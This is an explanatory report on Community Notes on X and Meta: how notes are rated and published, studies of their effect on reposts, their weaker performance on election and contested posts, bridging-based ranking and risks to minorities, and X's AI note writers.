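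*Community Notes*, Meta's guide to its version of the system, describes how users request and write notes. For example, a Facebook user who sees a video of a flooded subway station captioned "New York this morning" and suspects that it is years old can request a note from the post's menu. The post may then appear in a list that contributors see. A contributor can write up to 500 characters and must link to a source, such as a news report from the year of the flood.

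The note then enters a feed where other contributors rate it helpful or not helpful. Meta prioritizes notes on recent and fast-spreading posts, and it counts contributors' ratings only after they have made ten. If contributors who have usually disagreed in the past find the note helpful, Facebook shows it under the post and its reshares. Contributors can also vote to add it to identical or nearly identical posts, which matters when many accounts upload the same clip. The post's author gets an alert and can ask different contributors to review the note, but cannot remove it. New ratings can still take the note down or bring it back for two weeks, after which its status is fixed.

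X's process is much the same, with a limit of 280 characters. According to Laprevotte, X waits a further 30 to 60 minutes before showing a note that passes. A displayed note needed a score of 0.40 to qualify and keeps its status unless its score falls below 0.39.

A note that passes may not stay up. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) traced a note on an X post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine in a recording. A contributor proposed the note on the day of the post, and X displayed it about three hours later. The account behind the post then asked its Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about 24 hours later its status was back to "Needs More Ratings".

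### Open data at X, closed data at Meta

X's Community Notes is the oldest and largest system for attaching notes to posts. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. About 40,000 people write notes in a typical month, and about 605,000 write or rate them.

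| | X | Facebook, Instagram and Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Who may write | People with a verified phone number, an account at least six months old and no recent violations, once their ratings of others' notes have proved useful | Adults in the United States with an account more than six months old, in good standing, and a verified phone number or two-factor login |
| Where notes appear | Worldwide | United States |
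| Scoring code | Public | Not public |
| Ratings | Public | Not public |
| Share of notes displayed | 9–11% | 6% |

The 6% comes from an Oversight Board opinion that Laprevotte cites. He writes that Meta adopted X's published algorithm but runs a closed-source version of it. Anyone can browse Meta's published notes, and Meta says it is working on how to share more, but outsiders cannot recompute a note's score as they can on X.

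Meta has also begun signing up contributors in 16 Latin American countries, where it does not yet display notes and still uses professional fact-checkers. It had asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, the Board recommended in March 2026 that Meta withhold notes wherever they might cause harm until it could show that it had reduced the risk. Meta agreed to implement the recommendation in part.

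TikTok calls its version Footnotes, and YouTube has tested a similar feature. Laprevotte describes both as pilots. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) still call X's system the only large-scale one on a mainstream platform. All the evidence on spread below comes from X.

### What happens to reposts after a note appears

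Reposts slow as a post ages, so a drop after a note appears is not enough to show that the note caused it. The three main studies therefore compare posts where X displayed a note with posts where someone proposed a note but X did not display it.

Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, compared 575 English-language tweets whose notes scored just above the publication threshold (0.40 to 0.43) with 711 whose notes scored just below it (0.37 to 0.40). Notes with such close scores should be of similar quality, so the tweets differ mainly in whether readers saw the note. After a note appeared, retweets were 49% lower than they would otherwise have been, replies 32% lower and quote tweets 35% lower. A second method, which paired tweets that had spread equally up to that point, gave a 52% fall in retweets.

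Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared each noted post with an average of several posts without a displayed note, chosen so that the average matched the noted post's history before its note appeared. Chuai and colleagues matched noted posts one to one with posts without a displayed note, based on the author's followers, the topic, the tone and similar features, then compared how reposts changed in the two groups.

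| Researchers | Period | Comparison | Fall in reposts after the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | Dec 2022–Dec 2023 | Notes just above and just below the threshold | 49% |
| Slaughter and colleagues | March–June 2023 | An average of posts with the same history | 46% |
| Chuai and colleagues | Oct 2022–June 2024 | Matched posts | 61% |

The results are closer than they appear in the table. For the four months that overlap with Slaughter and colleagues' period, Chuai and colleagues' estimates range from 46% to 55%. Their overall average is higher because notes became more effective in later months.

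None of these studies assigned notes at random. Posts whose notes win agreement may be more plainly false than those whose notes don't, and might have lost momentum anyway. The threshold comparison reduces this problem, and Chuai and colleagues found that their two groups followed nearly the same trend in the hours before the note. The only randomized evidence is an internal test from Twitter's pilot phase, cited by Renault and colleagues. It found 25% to 34% fewer retweets, but the company did not release the data. All three members of the Renault team also worked on the 2026 paper, so the studies are not all independent. Even so, a displayed note very likely cuts later reposts by a third or more.

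The effect was almost the same for left-leaning and right-leaning reposters, at about 62.5% each, as one would hope from notes selected for cross-group agreement. It was weaker for people who had interacted with the author before (59%) than for strangers (68%). It was also weaker for posts from verified or widely followed accounts and for posts about politics or health. Notes should therefore be less effective against an influencer who sells outrage to a loyal audience.

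The 2026 paper is inconsistent about posts with media, so it is of limited help for AI-generated pictures and video. According to its results section, notes worked less well on posts with media, but according to its discussion section, media strengthened the effect.

Slaughter and colleagues found that likes fell by 44%, about as much as reposts, but views fell less. Views better measure how many people a falsehood reaches, so the figures for reposts probably overstate the reduction in exposure.

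Some people also delete their posts after a note is attached. Renault and colleagues found that 15.8% of tweets with notes just above the threshold had disappeared, against 8.6% of those just below it. Chuai and colleagues found a similar effect, a 94% increase in the odds of deletion. X does not supply repost histories for deleted posts, so the studies of reposts miss cases where a note stopped the spread completely.

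### Why the total effect is much smaller

A note cannot undo the reposts that happened before it appeared. Roughly,

total reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction after the note.

Renault and colleagues found that a tweet typically gets half of its retweets within 5 hours and 80% within 16, while notes took 15.5 hours on average to appear. They estimate that notes cut total retweets by 16%. This is more than the 10% that would come from halving the last 20% of retweets, because notes arrive faster on tweets that many people see.

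Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes reduced the total spread of the posts they were attached to by 15%. The typical delay between a post and its note was 18.1 hours. Only 13.5% of displayed notes appeared before their posts had received half of their reposts. If every note had appeared two hours after its post, the total reduction would have been 52%. Notes that appeared after 24 hours had no significant effect on total spread.

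Reported delays differ because some notes appear on very old posts, which raises the average. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median delay is 18.1 hours but the mean is 62.9 hours. Fortune (2025) describes a study by DDIA, a research group, in which the average fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. Averages that long are a poor guide to the typical note, but even the 18.1-hour median is slow for a post that spreads mostly in one afternoon.

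The 15% figure also covers only posts that displayed a note, so it leaves out the much greater spread of posts that never did. Chuai and colleagues collected 237,180 posts that someone had tried to correct, and X had displayed a note on 36,082 of them, or 15%. Noted posts averaged 1,792 reposts, against a predicted 2,222 without the notes. If notes prevented 430 reposts on every noted post, they prevented about 15.5 million in total, while the whole collection received 431 million. On that rough calculation, notes prevented about 3.5% of the reposts the collection would otherwise have received. This figure understates how well notes limit the spread of falsehoods because some of the posts without notes did not deserve one. It also overstates it because the collection omits misleading posts that nobody tried to correct.

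This helps explain why an earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023), found no reduction in engagement. The study covered tweets from July 2021 to April 2023. The feature opened to all US users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December, and the researchers found no evidence that either step reduced retweets or likes on misleading tweets. They suggested that notes came too late. They also found no reduction when they compared tweets that displayed notes with tweets that did not.

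Renault and colleagues object that this comparison used each tweet's final totals, which mix reposts from before and after the note. If a note halves the last fifth of a tweet's spread, the effect is hard to see in the final total. The period also covers the months when notes were slowest and least effective. The two findings are compatible because a displayed note slows a post, but too few notes appeared early enough for the launch to have a visible effect on misleading posts in general.

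### How many notes readers see

About nine in ten notes never reach ordinary readers. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4% of notes had Helpful status, 87.1% needed more ratings, and the rest were rated not helpful. X published 10.7% of the notes in Laprevotte's more recent collection.

Not every unpublished note is a failure. Several people may write notes on the same post, some notes are poor, and X does not display notes arguing that a post needs none. Automated accounts can also lower the publication rate. DDIA found that the most prolific English-language contributor was a bot-like account that flagged cryptocurrency scams and had submitted more than 43,000 notes, of which 3.1% were published. A falling publication rate could therefore mean that people agree less often or that software submits more notes.

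A better measure is the share of posts that end up with a note. Laprevotte cites research by De and colleagues finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed any. Coverage can be as low on important subjects such as elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 93.1% of the false midterm claims checked by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had no note.

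Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the share of notes that were published had been falling since May 2024. Over a similar period, a smaller share of new writers stayed. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 34% of those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% of those who started in the second half. Losing a few of the busiest writers would matter a great deal, because the top 1% have written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024.

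The two trends may be connected, since people may give up if nobody sees their work. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing new authors whose first notes scored just above and just below the publication threshold. About 69% of those just below it wrote a second note. Publication raised that share by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to +23.5, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a large one. Laprevotte cites the same study as showing that published authors were far more likely to continue, but the version with data up to June 2026 does not support so firm a claim.

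In May 2025, X accidentally stopped displaying notes for a short time, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. This suggests visible results matter to many contributors, though the outage may have kept some away for technical reasons. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues also report that a handful of AI writers now produce most of the notes that earn Helpful status, so the number published could hold steady even as human authors leave.

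### Publishing by precedent

X could display more notes without anyone writing more, because many good notes go unpublished for lack of ratings. Laprevotte's precedent rule, which judges a new note's ratings against those of notes X has already published, is meant to get such notes published. In his replay, the rule added 39% to the 91,670 notes X had published, which would have raised the published share from 10.7% to 14.9%.

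The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in coverage. For the 69,074 notes that both systems published, the rule acted first 69% of the time, with a median lead of 0.9 hours after allowing for X's holding period and the time it takes to process ratings. The mean lead was 9.3 hours because X was very slow to publish some notes. One in ten took more than 35.6 hours under X's system, compared with 18.5 hours under the rule. But most reposts have usually happened by then, so much of that gain would come too late to affect them.

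If each added note prevented as many reposts as an existing one, the rule would raise the estimate above from roughly 3.5% to nearly 5%. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but notes would still not prevent most of the spread.

About a third (34%) of the notes added by Laprevotte's rule would no longer meet its standard by the time their status was locked, after more ratings had come in. Laprevotte suggests rechecking all added notes until then, as X does with its own. That would leave 22,351, which random raters judged as helpful as X's published notes (91% favourable ratings for both). Loosening X's newer Gaussian scorer would be simpler and might work as well. When Laprevotte loosened his reconstruction of it to publish about as many extra notes as his rule, the notes that only the scorer added were rated slightly better than those that only his rule added.

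In Laprevotte's simulated attacks by accounts with an established rating history, the rule also made it harder for one account to block notes but easier for several to push them through. A single hostile account could block 24.4% of the published notes it targeted under X's core model alone, and 5.6% with the rule added. But five cooperating accounts could push through 17.7% of the pending notes they targeted, up from 4.0%. A stricter version, which requires a note to pass even without its strongest supporting rating, lowers the five accounts' success rate to 11.9%, but it adds only 19,927 notes and shortens the median lead to about ten minutes.

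Whether it is worse to block a good note or publish a bad one depends on the notes. A wrongly blocked note leaves a false post uncorrected, which is already the usual outcome, while a wrongly published one shows everyone who sees the post a false or partisan correction that both sides appear to endorse. X's designers have always treated publishing a bad note as the greater danger, so they might reject the trade even though it would publish more good notes. The replay also cannot show how people would have rated the additional notes once they were displayed.

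### What a note does to a post's ranking and its author's income

A note does not directly lower a post's ranking on X. Chuai and colleagues state that X's open-source recommendation code contains no penalty for noted posts, and they attribute the whole fall in reposts to readers' choices. They also found no jump in account suspensions at the publication threshold. A note may still affect ranking indirectly, because the engagement model is less likely to recommend a post with fewer likes and reposts. Meta likewise says that a note does not limit who sees a post or how widely people can share it.

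X and Meta could also use cross-group agreement to demote posts that receive notes, since they already trust it enough to display the notes. Chuai and colleagues cite Meta's claim that its earlier approach, labelling and demoting posts that fact-checkers had found false, cut later sharing by about 80%, compared with 61% for notes on X. The gap may partly reflect different posts and different ways of counting.

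Alerts are a milder measure, aimed at people who saw the post before it had a note. Meta notifies some of those who commented on a post, reposted it or requested a note. In July 2026 Elon Musk said that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive notes (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that this appears to repeat something X already did. The studies of reposts cannot show whether such alerts change what people believe.

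Correcting users with a note does not seem to make their later posts less misleading. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares users for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts with similar users whose posts displayed no note. The researchers scored 2.6 million posts for how misleading they were and found no detectable improvement among the corrected users.

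Withholding payment may work better than reducing reach. Nieman Lab's *Posts corrected by Community Notes on X* (2023) reports that in October 2023, X made posts with a Community Note ineligible for revenue sharing. Delay should matter less for payment than for reach, because X paid creators every two weeks, so a note that arrives a day late can still cancel the payment. But losing the income from single posts does little to stop mass production. In the earlier example, a maker of AI-generated posts spent 5 cents on each and earned an average of 20 cents. If notes cancelled the payment on half of the viral posts, the average income would fall to 10 cents, which is still a profit.

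From 3 March 2026, according to X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*, creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it lost payments for all their posts for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* reported that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said a Community Note or metadata from AI tools would alert the company. Cross-group agreement on a note can therefore lead to a creator losing income, as well as to a label on the post. This also gives hostile raters a reason to put notes on a rival's videos.

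Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* points out that the rule did not cover other kinds of AI content or accounts outside the payment programme. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, checked a sample of accounts that had received notes for misleading war footage. All of them had a blue tick, which Indicator took to mean they could earn money from their posts. But X also required 500 verified followers and 5 million impressions within three months, so some may not have qualified.

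X closed its revenue-sharing programme on 7 September 2026 and replaced it with one called Original Content Rewards. In the closure notice, X did not specify whether the new programme withholds payment for posts with notes attached or suspends creators over undisclosed AI video.

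## Contested subjects, where agreement seldom forms

A proposed note's chance of appearing on X depends heavily on its subject. In a 2026 *Science Advances* study, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation earned Helpful status, compared with 12% of all notes that called a post misleading. Hardly anyone defends a fake cryptocurrency giveaway, so people on both sides can agree on a correction. Agreement is harder when the subject is a rumour that one party stole an election, because some raters in the other party defend the rumour.

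### Notes during four elections

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used keywords to find notes about four national elections, from a month before each vote to a week after. They compared these with all notes from the same country and weeks.

| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
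| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

In the United States, an election note was less than half as likely to appear as the average note. In the three European countries, it was about a quarter less likely. The gap between election notes and notes on other subjects must be wider, because the average includes election notes.

Almost no notes appeared on posts from some prominent partisan accounts. Of Elon Musk's posts that had a proposed note, 3% ended up with a Helpful one. For Kamala Harris's campaign account, the share was below 0.1%. The true shares may be somewhat higher because these figures leave out deleted posts, and authors had deleted 33% of posts with a Helpful note, compared with 15% of the others.

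A low rate doesn't prove that good notes are failing, since people may write worse notes when they are attacking political opponents. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not judge the accuracy of the notes that X withheld. A small check in *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) suggests that X withholds both good and bad ones. The researchers, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, read the 25 most-rated notes on the 2024 US election. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and within X's standards, but X had displayed only two of those. The most-rated notes are probably also the most disputed, so X may display more than two in eleven of the good election notes overall.

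The same researchers sorted about 27,000 displayed notes by subject and found that roughly half dealt with lifestyle, culture and other light topics. Most of those on conspiracy theories concerned fringe beliefs, such as a flat earth or a faked moon landing. Claims with a large political following, such as election denial, were less likely to get a displayed note.

NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the X posts it sampled containing false claims about the 2026 US midterms had no note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). The Straits Times reports that 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of just under 190. Musk had advanced at least four of the false claims, and none of his posts carried a note.

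Research cited in the Oversight Board's March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, examined five prominent accounts that had spread false information during the 2024 riots that followed the Southport stabbings in Britain. The accounts posted 1,060 times during the riots, and one of those posts received a note. Not all of the posts were false, so these figures overstate the failure.

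In the simplified version of the scoring formula, a corrective note that one side approves unanimously still fails when slightly more than a fifth of raters on the other side mark it not helpful. If half of one party's raters believe a rumour and therefore defend it, a correction that everyone in the other party supports scores 0.25, below the 0.40 it needs.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore attribute the under-correction of polarizing posts to the system's design. X decides how much under-correction to accept when it sets the threshold and the penalties. A threshold of 0.25 would let that correction through, along with any partisan note that pleased all of one side and half of the other.

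### A vote count in Los Angeles

A false claim about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026 was unusually easy to check. DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that the Associated Press's automated feed loaded a batch of new votes in two steps, sixty seconds apart, on the night of 3 June. The first step added about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included the incumbent, Karen Bass, and the second added the votes for a group that included Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger. Someone took a screenshot between the two steps, and posts soon claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes. He had gained 21,870 over both steps, more than Bass's 12,850.

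County records showed this. The US attorney in Los Angeles, an official in Donald Trump's Justice Department, reviewed them and called the claim false. Meanwhile, Musk replied to accounts making the claim and boosted them.

DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, downloaded the Community Notes data on 10 June and found 60 notes on 29 posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim and eight defended it, but none reached Helpful status. Nearly all were held back by deadlock among raters rather than a shortage of ratings, according to NoteTracker, a Toronto Metropolitan University dashboard that distinguishes the two. DiResta concludes that disagreement along party lines can block a basic fact-check.

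DiResta chose the case because the system failed, so it cannot show how often this happens. She inferred the partisan split from the notes and their status histories and did not measure it rater by rater. Some raters may have rejected a note for its wording or its sources, but that is unlikely to explain why all 51 corrections failed, since different people wrote them and cited several independent sources.

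Notes on political posts sometimes win agreement. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the midterms. A language model classed 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as about US politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta had not let its professional fact-checkers flag. Many others added opinion or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

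Meta does not release the notes it withholds, so Mantzarlis could not calculate a success rate. A subject could account for a quarter of displayed notes and still have a very low success rate. On X, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classed 65% of the posts that attracted a proposed note as political.

### Whether a note without agreement would help

These numbers may overstate the harm of withholding contested notes. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) defends the agreement rule by arguing that it selects corrections that might change people's beliefs. If that is right, showing Pratt's supporters a correction they rated unhelpful would have changed few minds.

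However, the volunteers who rate notes may hold firmer views than the people who read posts. Some of the 25 million views probably came from readers with no settled opinion about the count, and a note could have informed them even if committed supporters dismissed it. The studies of reposts cannot show whether it would have, because they measured only notes that had already won agreement.

The rule may also protect trust in the notes that do appear. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that people across the political spectrum trust Community Notes partly because it seldom publishes notes on controversial subjects, and that publishing more of them could lower that trust. They present this as a possible paradox and did not test it.

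Platforms could also stop relying on agreement alone. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed to the Oversight Board a "fast lane" for certified fact-checkers, in which a platform might publish their notes automatically or give their ratings extra weight. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 21% of notes citing a professional fact-check became Helpful, nearly twice the overall rate, so raters do respond to such sources, though part of the difference may arise because fact-checkers choose claims with clear answers. A fast lane would get more corrections onto contested posts, but critics who accuse fact-checkers of bias could then call the notes biased too.

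### Controversial topics in a bridging feed

A bridging feed could hide a contested subject entirely, because it demotes even honest posts that only one side likes. Milli and colleagues found signs of this in their 2024 study of Facebook links. The simple bridging score that could raise source quality could also demote controversial topics.

Both results could have the same cause. Many low-quality partisan sites please only one side, and so does much careful writing about abortion or immigration. A score based on approval from both sides does not distinguish between them.

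Milli and colleagues suggest that a platform ranking many topics together may need to account for topic. One way is to compare each post only with others on the same subject. The example below uses invented numbers to test this idea on a feed with room for three posts.

| Post | Topic | Approval in A and B | Lower rate | Place overall | Place within topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rescued dog finds a home | Animals | 88%, 84% | 84% | 1 | 1 |
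| A kitten opens a door | Animals | 80%, 76% | 76% | 2 | 2 |
| Roadworks finish early | Roads | 70%, 64% | 64% | 3 | 1 |
| Next month's road closures | Roads | 61%, 58% | 58% | 4 | 2 |
| What a new asylum rule changes, with objections from both sides | Immigration | 46%, 38% | 38% | 5 | 1 |
| The case for more work visas | Immigration | 72%, 15% | 15% | 6 | 2 |
| "Group A is importing criminals" | Immigration | 3%, 61% | 3% | 7 | 3 |

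If the platform ranks all seven posts together, the feed shows the dog, the kitten and the finished roadworks, but nothing about immigration. If it instead takes the best post from each topic, the asylum explainer replaces the kitten and the attack on Group A is still left out, as intended.

Ranking within topics works less well against a made-up controversy. Suppose the feed gains a fourth place and a fourth topic, an invented story that the election office burned ballots, and the two posts about it score 5% and 2%. The better post ranks seventh of nine overall but first within its topic, so it gets a place. A minimum score of 30% would keep it out and still admit the asylum explainer. But on some real controversies the best honest post might reach only 25%, and the same minimum would then remove the whole subject.

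The result also depends on how the platform divides topics. If it groups roads and immigration under "politics", the roadworks post takes the only political place. If it splits immigration into "border crime" and "refugee rights", partisan posts compete mainly with posts from their own side.

A platform could instead score each post by how far it beats its topic's average, but then adding bad posts to a topic raises the scores of the others. The average lower rate for immigration is 19%, so the visa post, at 15%, is 4 points below it. If someone floods the topic with ten generated posts that nobody approves of, the average drops to 4%. The visa post is then 11 points above average and outranks the dog post, which is 4 points above the average for animals.

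Stray and colleagues tried a broad version of within-topic ranking in their Diverse Approval arm, which replaced political posts only with other political posts so that non-political content could not crowd them out. But the arm treated politics as one topic, so mild political posts could still displace posts on the most divisive subjects. None of the Challenge's arms compared ranking within narrow topics with ranking across them.

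### Dissent and minority views

The objection that bridging could stifle politics is as old as Ovadya's proposal. Clyde (2022) responded to an early draft with *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*.

Bridging-based ranking can limit the reach of a demand that is unpopular but not especially partisan. Suppose that disabled residents ask a town to pay for ramps at every bus stop, and that 20% of Group A and 20% of Group B approve of their post. The groups do not disagree with each other, but a feed that ranks posts by the lower of the two approval rates would still show the post to few people, so few would have a chance to be persuaded. An engagement-based feed might have spread it, since angry replies about the cost would count in its favour.

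In their working paper *Bridging Systems* (2023), Ovadya and Thorburn state a different aim, which is to increase understanding and trust across divides, "creating space for productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation". They illustrate bridging with posts that both parties like, but warn that this picture is oversimplified.

Whether a real score serves that purpose depends on what people mean by approval. If opponents of the ramps will mark a well-argued post in favor of them as worth reading, the argument can continue in a better form. Designers have tried to encourage this by asking about usefulness rather than agreement. Community Notes asks whether a note is helpful, and the Diverse Approval arm asked a model whether each party would find a post valuable. But the Los Angeles raters were also judging helpfulness, and enough of them rejected accurate corrections that none were shown.

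A platform could protect minorities by choosing posts as a set. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies justified representation, a standard from voting theory, to a platform's highlighted comments. If a platform picks *k* comments for *n* users, the standard requires that in any group of at least *n* ÷ *k* users who all approve of the same comment, at least one member approves of a comment the platform picked.

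With 100 users and five places, a group needs 20 members to qualify for protection. The ramp post has exactly 20 supporters, so the platform must give a place to that post or to another comment that at least one of them supports. It can fill the remaining places by bridging score. The rule also protects 20 people who support the same insulting post, but it doesn't protect a group of 19. Tech Policy Press' *Can Social Media Bring Us Together?* describes a related proposal by Thorburn and colleagues, which pairs bridging with "balancing" so that communities get a fair share of attention.

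### Societies that divide along several lines

Bridging-based ranking may push a minority's posts down in a feed. In a notes system, the minority may face a wrong or hostile correction that everyone else supports. The Oversight Board examined this risk in its advice on Meta's plans to expand Community Notes.

Meta's system, like X's, learns a single line of disagreement from ratings, and that line may not be the one that matters. A technical expert told the Board that a country might have a clear liberal-conservative divide while its contributors rate notes according to whether the post contains a meme or supports a particular football star. The software would then look for agreement across that division instead of the political one.

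The Board was most concerned about cases where two large groups disagree on most things but share a prejudice against a third. A note that targets the third group could win approval at both ends of the line, and the software would treat that approval as common ground. In the simplified model, if everyone else finds such a note helpful, a minority spread evenly along the line can block it only by casting more than a tenth of the ratings. A group that makes up 15% of the population but is half as likely as others to take part casts about 8%, so it could not block the note.

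A group of South Asian organizations gave the Board some evidence of majority dominance in X's notes on India, where religion, caste, language and party overlap. The Board found this evidence too limited to generalize from, but plausible enough for Meta to investigate. More reassuringly, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the learned line follows the main political divide in 13 countries. The match was closest in Poland and weakest in Israel, and in Japan and Brazil the line also reflected attitudes to elites. But the 13 did not include India or any African country, and even a line that captures the main divide perfectly can miss a smaller group.

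Experts told the Board that the software could technically use several lines at once. If it learned a second line, with the minority at one end and everyone else at the other, the hostile note would score close to zero. But if the platform requires agreement on every line, each added line gives another group the power to block a note. Protecting minorities from bad notes in this way would therefore leave even more false posts on contested subjects uncorrected.

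The Board advised Meta to use "extreme caution" in countries with several divides, but did not ask it to exclude them all. It suggested testing first in places that resemble those where Meta already has data. It also recommended keeping notes out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and giving more weight to harms that notes might cause than to harms they might fail to prevent. Meta had provided only limited figures, so the Board based much of its reasoning on research about X.

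In its June 2026 response, Meta promised to update the Board on its criteria for expansion, which it said might include a risk matrix and rules for delaying a launch around elections. It did not commit to modeling more than one line of division.

Meta began its Latin American test three months later. *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Board called notes an insufficient substitute for professional fact-checkers. The Board had also advised Meta to leave countries with repressive human rights records out of the first expansion until it could show that it protects contributors' privacy. The test countries include Venezuela and El Salvador (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*). Notes from the test stay hidden, so a hostile or mistaken one cannot yet mislead the public, but a government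 might identify contributors as soon as they write one.

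## AI-written notes judged by cross-group agreement

X has accepted Community Notes from AI writers since September 2025. The same raters judge these notes and notes by people, and both need the same cross-group approval to appear. This makes Community Notes the clearest working test of AI-generated text selected by a bridging rule. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), co-written by members of X's Community Notes staff, proposed this arrangement, in which people and language models both write notes but only people decide which ones readers see. The paper also proposed training the models on the ratings, so that they would learn to write notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful.

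### Admission, posts and quotas

The engineers who run Community Notes describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). A developer connects a program to an interface that supplies posts and accepts notes. Before raters see any of its work, the program must pass three checks on its 50 most recent notes:

- At least 95% of the notes must have links that open.
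- A classifier must clear at least 98% of them of harassment and abuse.
- A second classifier, ClaimOpinion, predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the lowest fifth of notes that earned Helpful status, and no more than 30% may score below the lowest twentieth.

The last standard is lenient, since 80% of Helpful notes meet the first threshold by definition. None of the checks tests whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 submitted notes to raters, and 19 of those were still active in June 2026. Of the 33 that did not submit notes, only five failed the ClaimOpinion check. Most of the rest either never finished their 50 notes or passed but published nothing.

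Admitted writers choose from four feeds of posts that users have questioned. A post usually enters the largest feed first, perhaps because someone asked X's chatbot Grok whether it was true. It moves into smaller feeds as more people request a note.

| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of posts | Share of posts with a Helpful human note that the feed included | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
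| Small | 428 | 10 hours | 24% | Every admitted writer |
| Large | 2,308 | 10 hours | 53% | Writers with 100 notes and a good record |
| XL | 6,489 | 9 hours | 70% | The same |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3 hours | 73% | Writers who also have at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in 90 days |

A writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate,

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) ÷ all notes.

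The two-week hit rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers are not penalized for choosing obscure posts. Suppose 100 notes count, and raters have found 14 helpful and 2 not helpful. Subtracting the 2 from the 14 gives a hit rate of 12%, which allows 110 notes a day. If two more of the undecided notes became Helpful, the rate would be 14% and the limit 170. A rate of 20% allows the maximum of 500. The formula does not apply to human writers, whose average hit rate on comparable notes is only 1.4%. An AI writer with that rate would get the minimum of five notes a day.

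The formula rewards agreement regardless of how important the subject is. At the publication rates that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured, an AI writer that covered only scams (39%) could submit 500 notes a day, while one that covered only the 2024 US election (6.9%) could submit at most 28. Operators who want to submit many notes therefore have a reason to avoid divisive posts.

### X's own writer

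The most active AI writer is X's own program, the Community Writer. A model first predicts which posts could get a Helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research each post, and each version drafts up to three notes or declines to write any. One version has had extra training on what raters found helpful. ClaimOpinion picks each version's best draft, and further models reject drafts that look unlikely to win approval. One of these models compares screenshots of the post and the cited page, so a note calling a picture old must cite a page showing the same picture.

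After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute. X supplies the ratings in three groups, based on where the raters fall on the viewpoint line. The program deletes a note that seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026 it drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 reached Helpful status.

Human raters still make the final decision, but a prediction of that decision has already influenced how the AI was trained, which posts it wrote notes for, which drafts were chosen and which notes were deleted. This saves raters a lot of work, but it may also remove corrections that would have slowly won agreement, because early rejection by one side looks like a sign of failure.

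### Two comparisons with human notes

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. It reports that 18.0% of the notes by 24 AI accounts reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that reached either Helpful or Not Helpful status, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were Helpful.

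Neither comparison is between equivalent sets of notes. AI writers chose from posts that users had already flagged, while people can write about any post. Every AI note called its post misleading, but 17.6% of human notes argued that the post was not misleading, and X does not display those. Without them, the human rate would be about 10.8%. The second measure excludes notes that X's software held back because only one side supported them, which are the notes that failed to bridge. Even so, AI did better in every main subject, including politics (15.8% against 5.7%), so the quota may discourage writers from covering political posts less than the election figures suggest.

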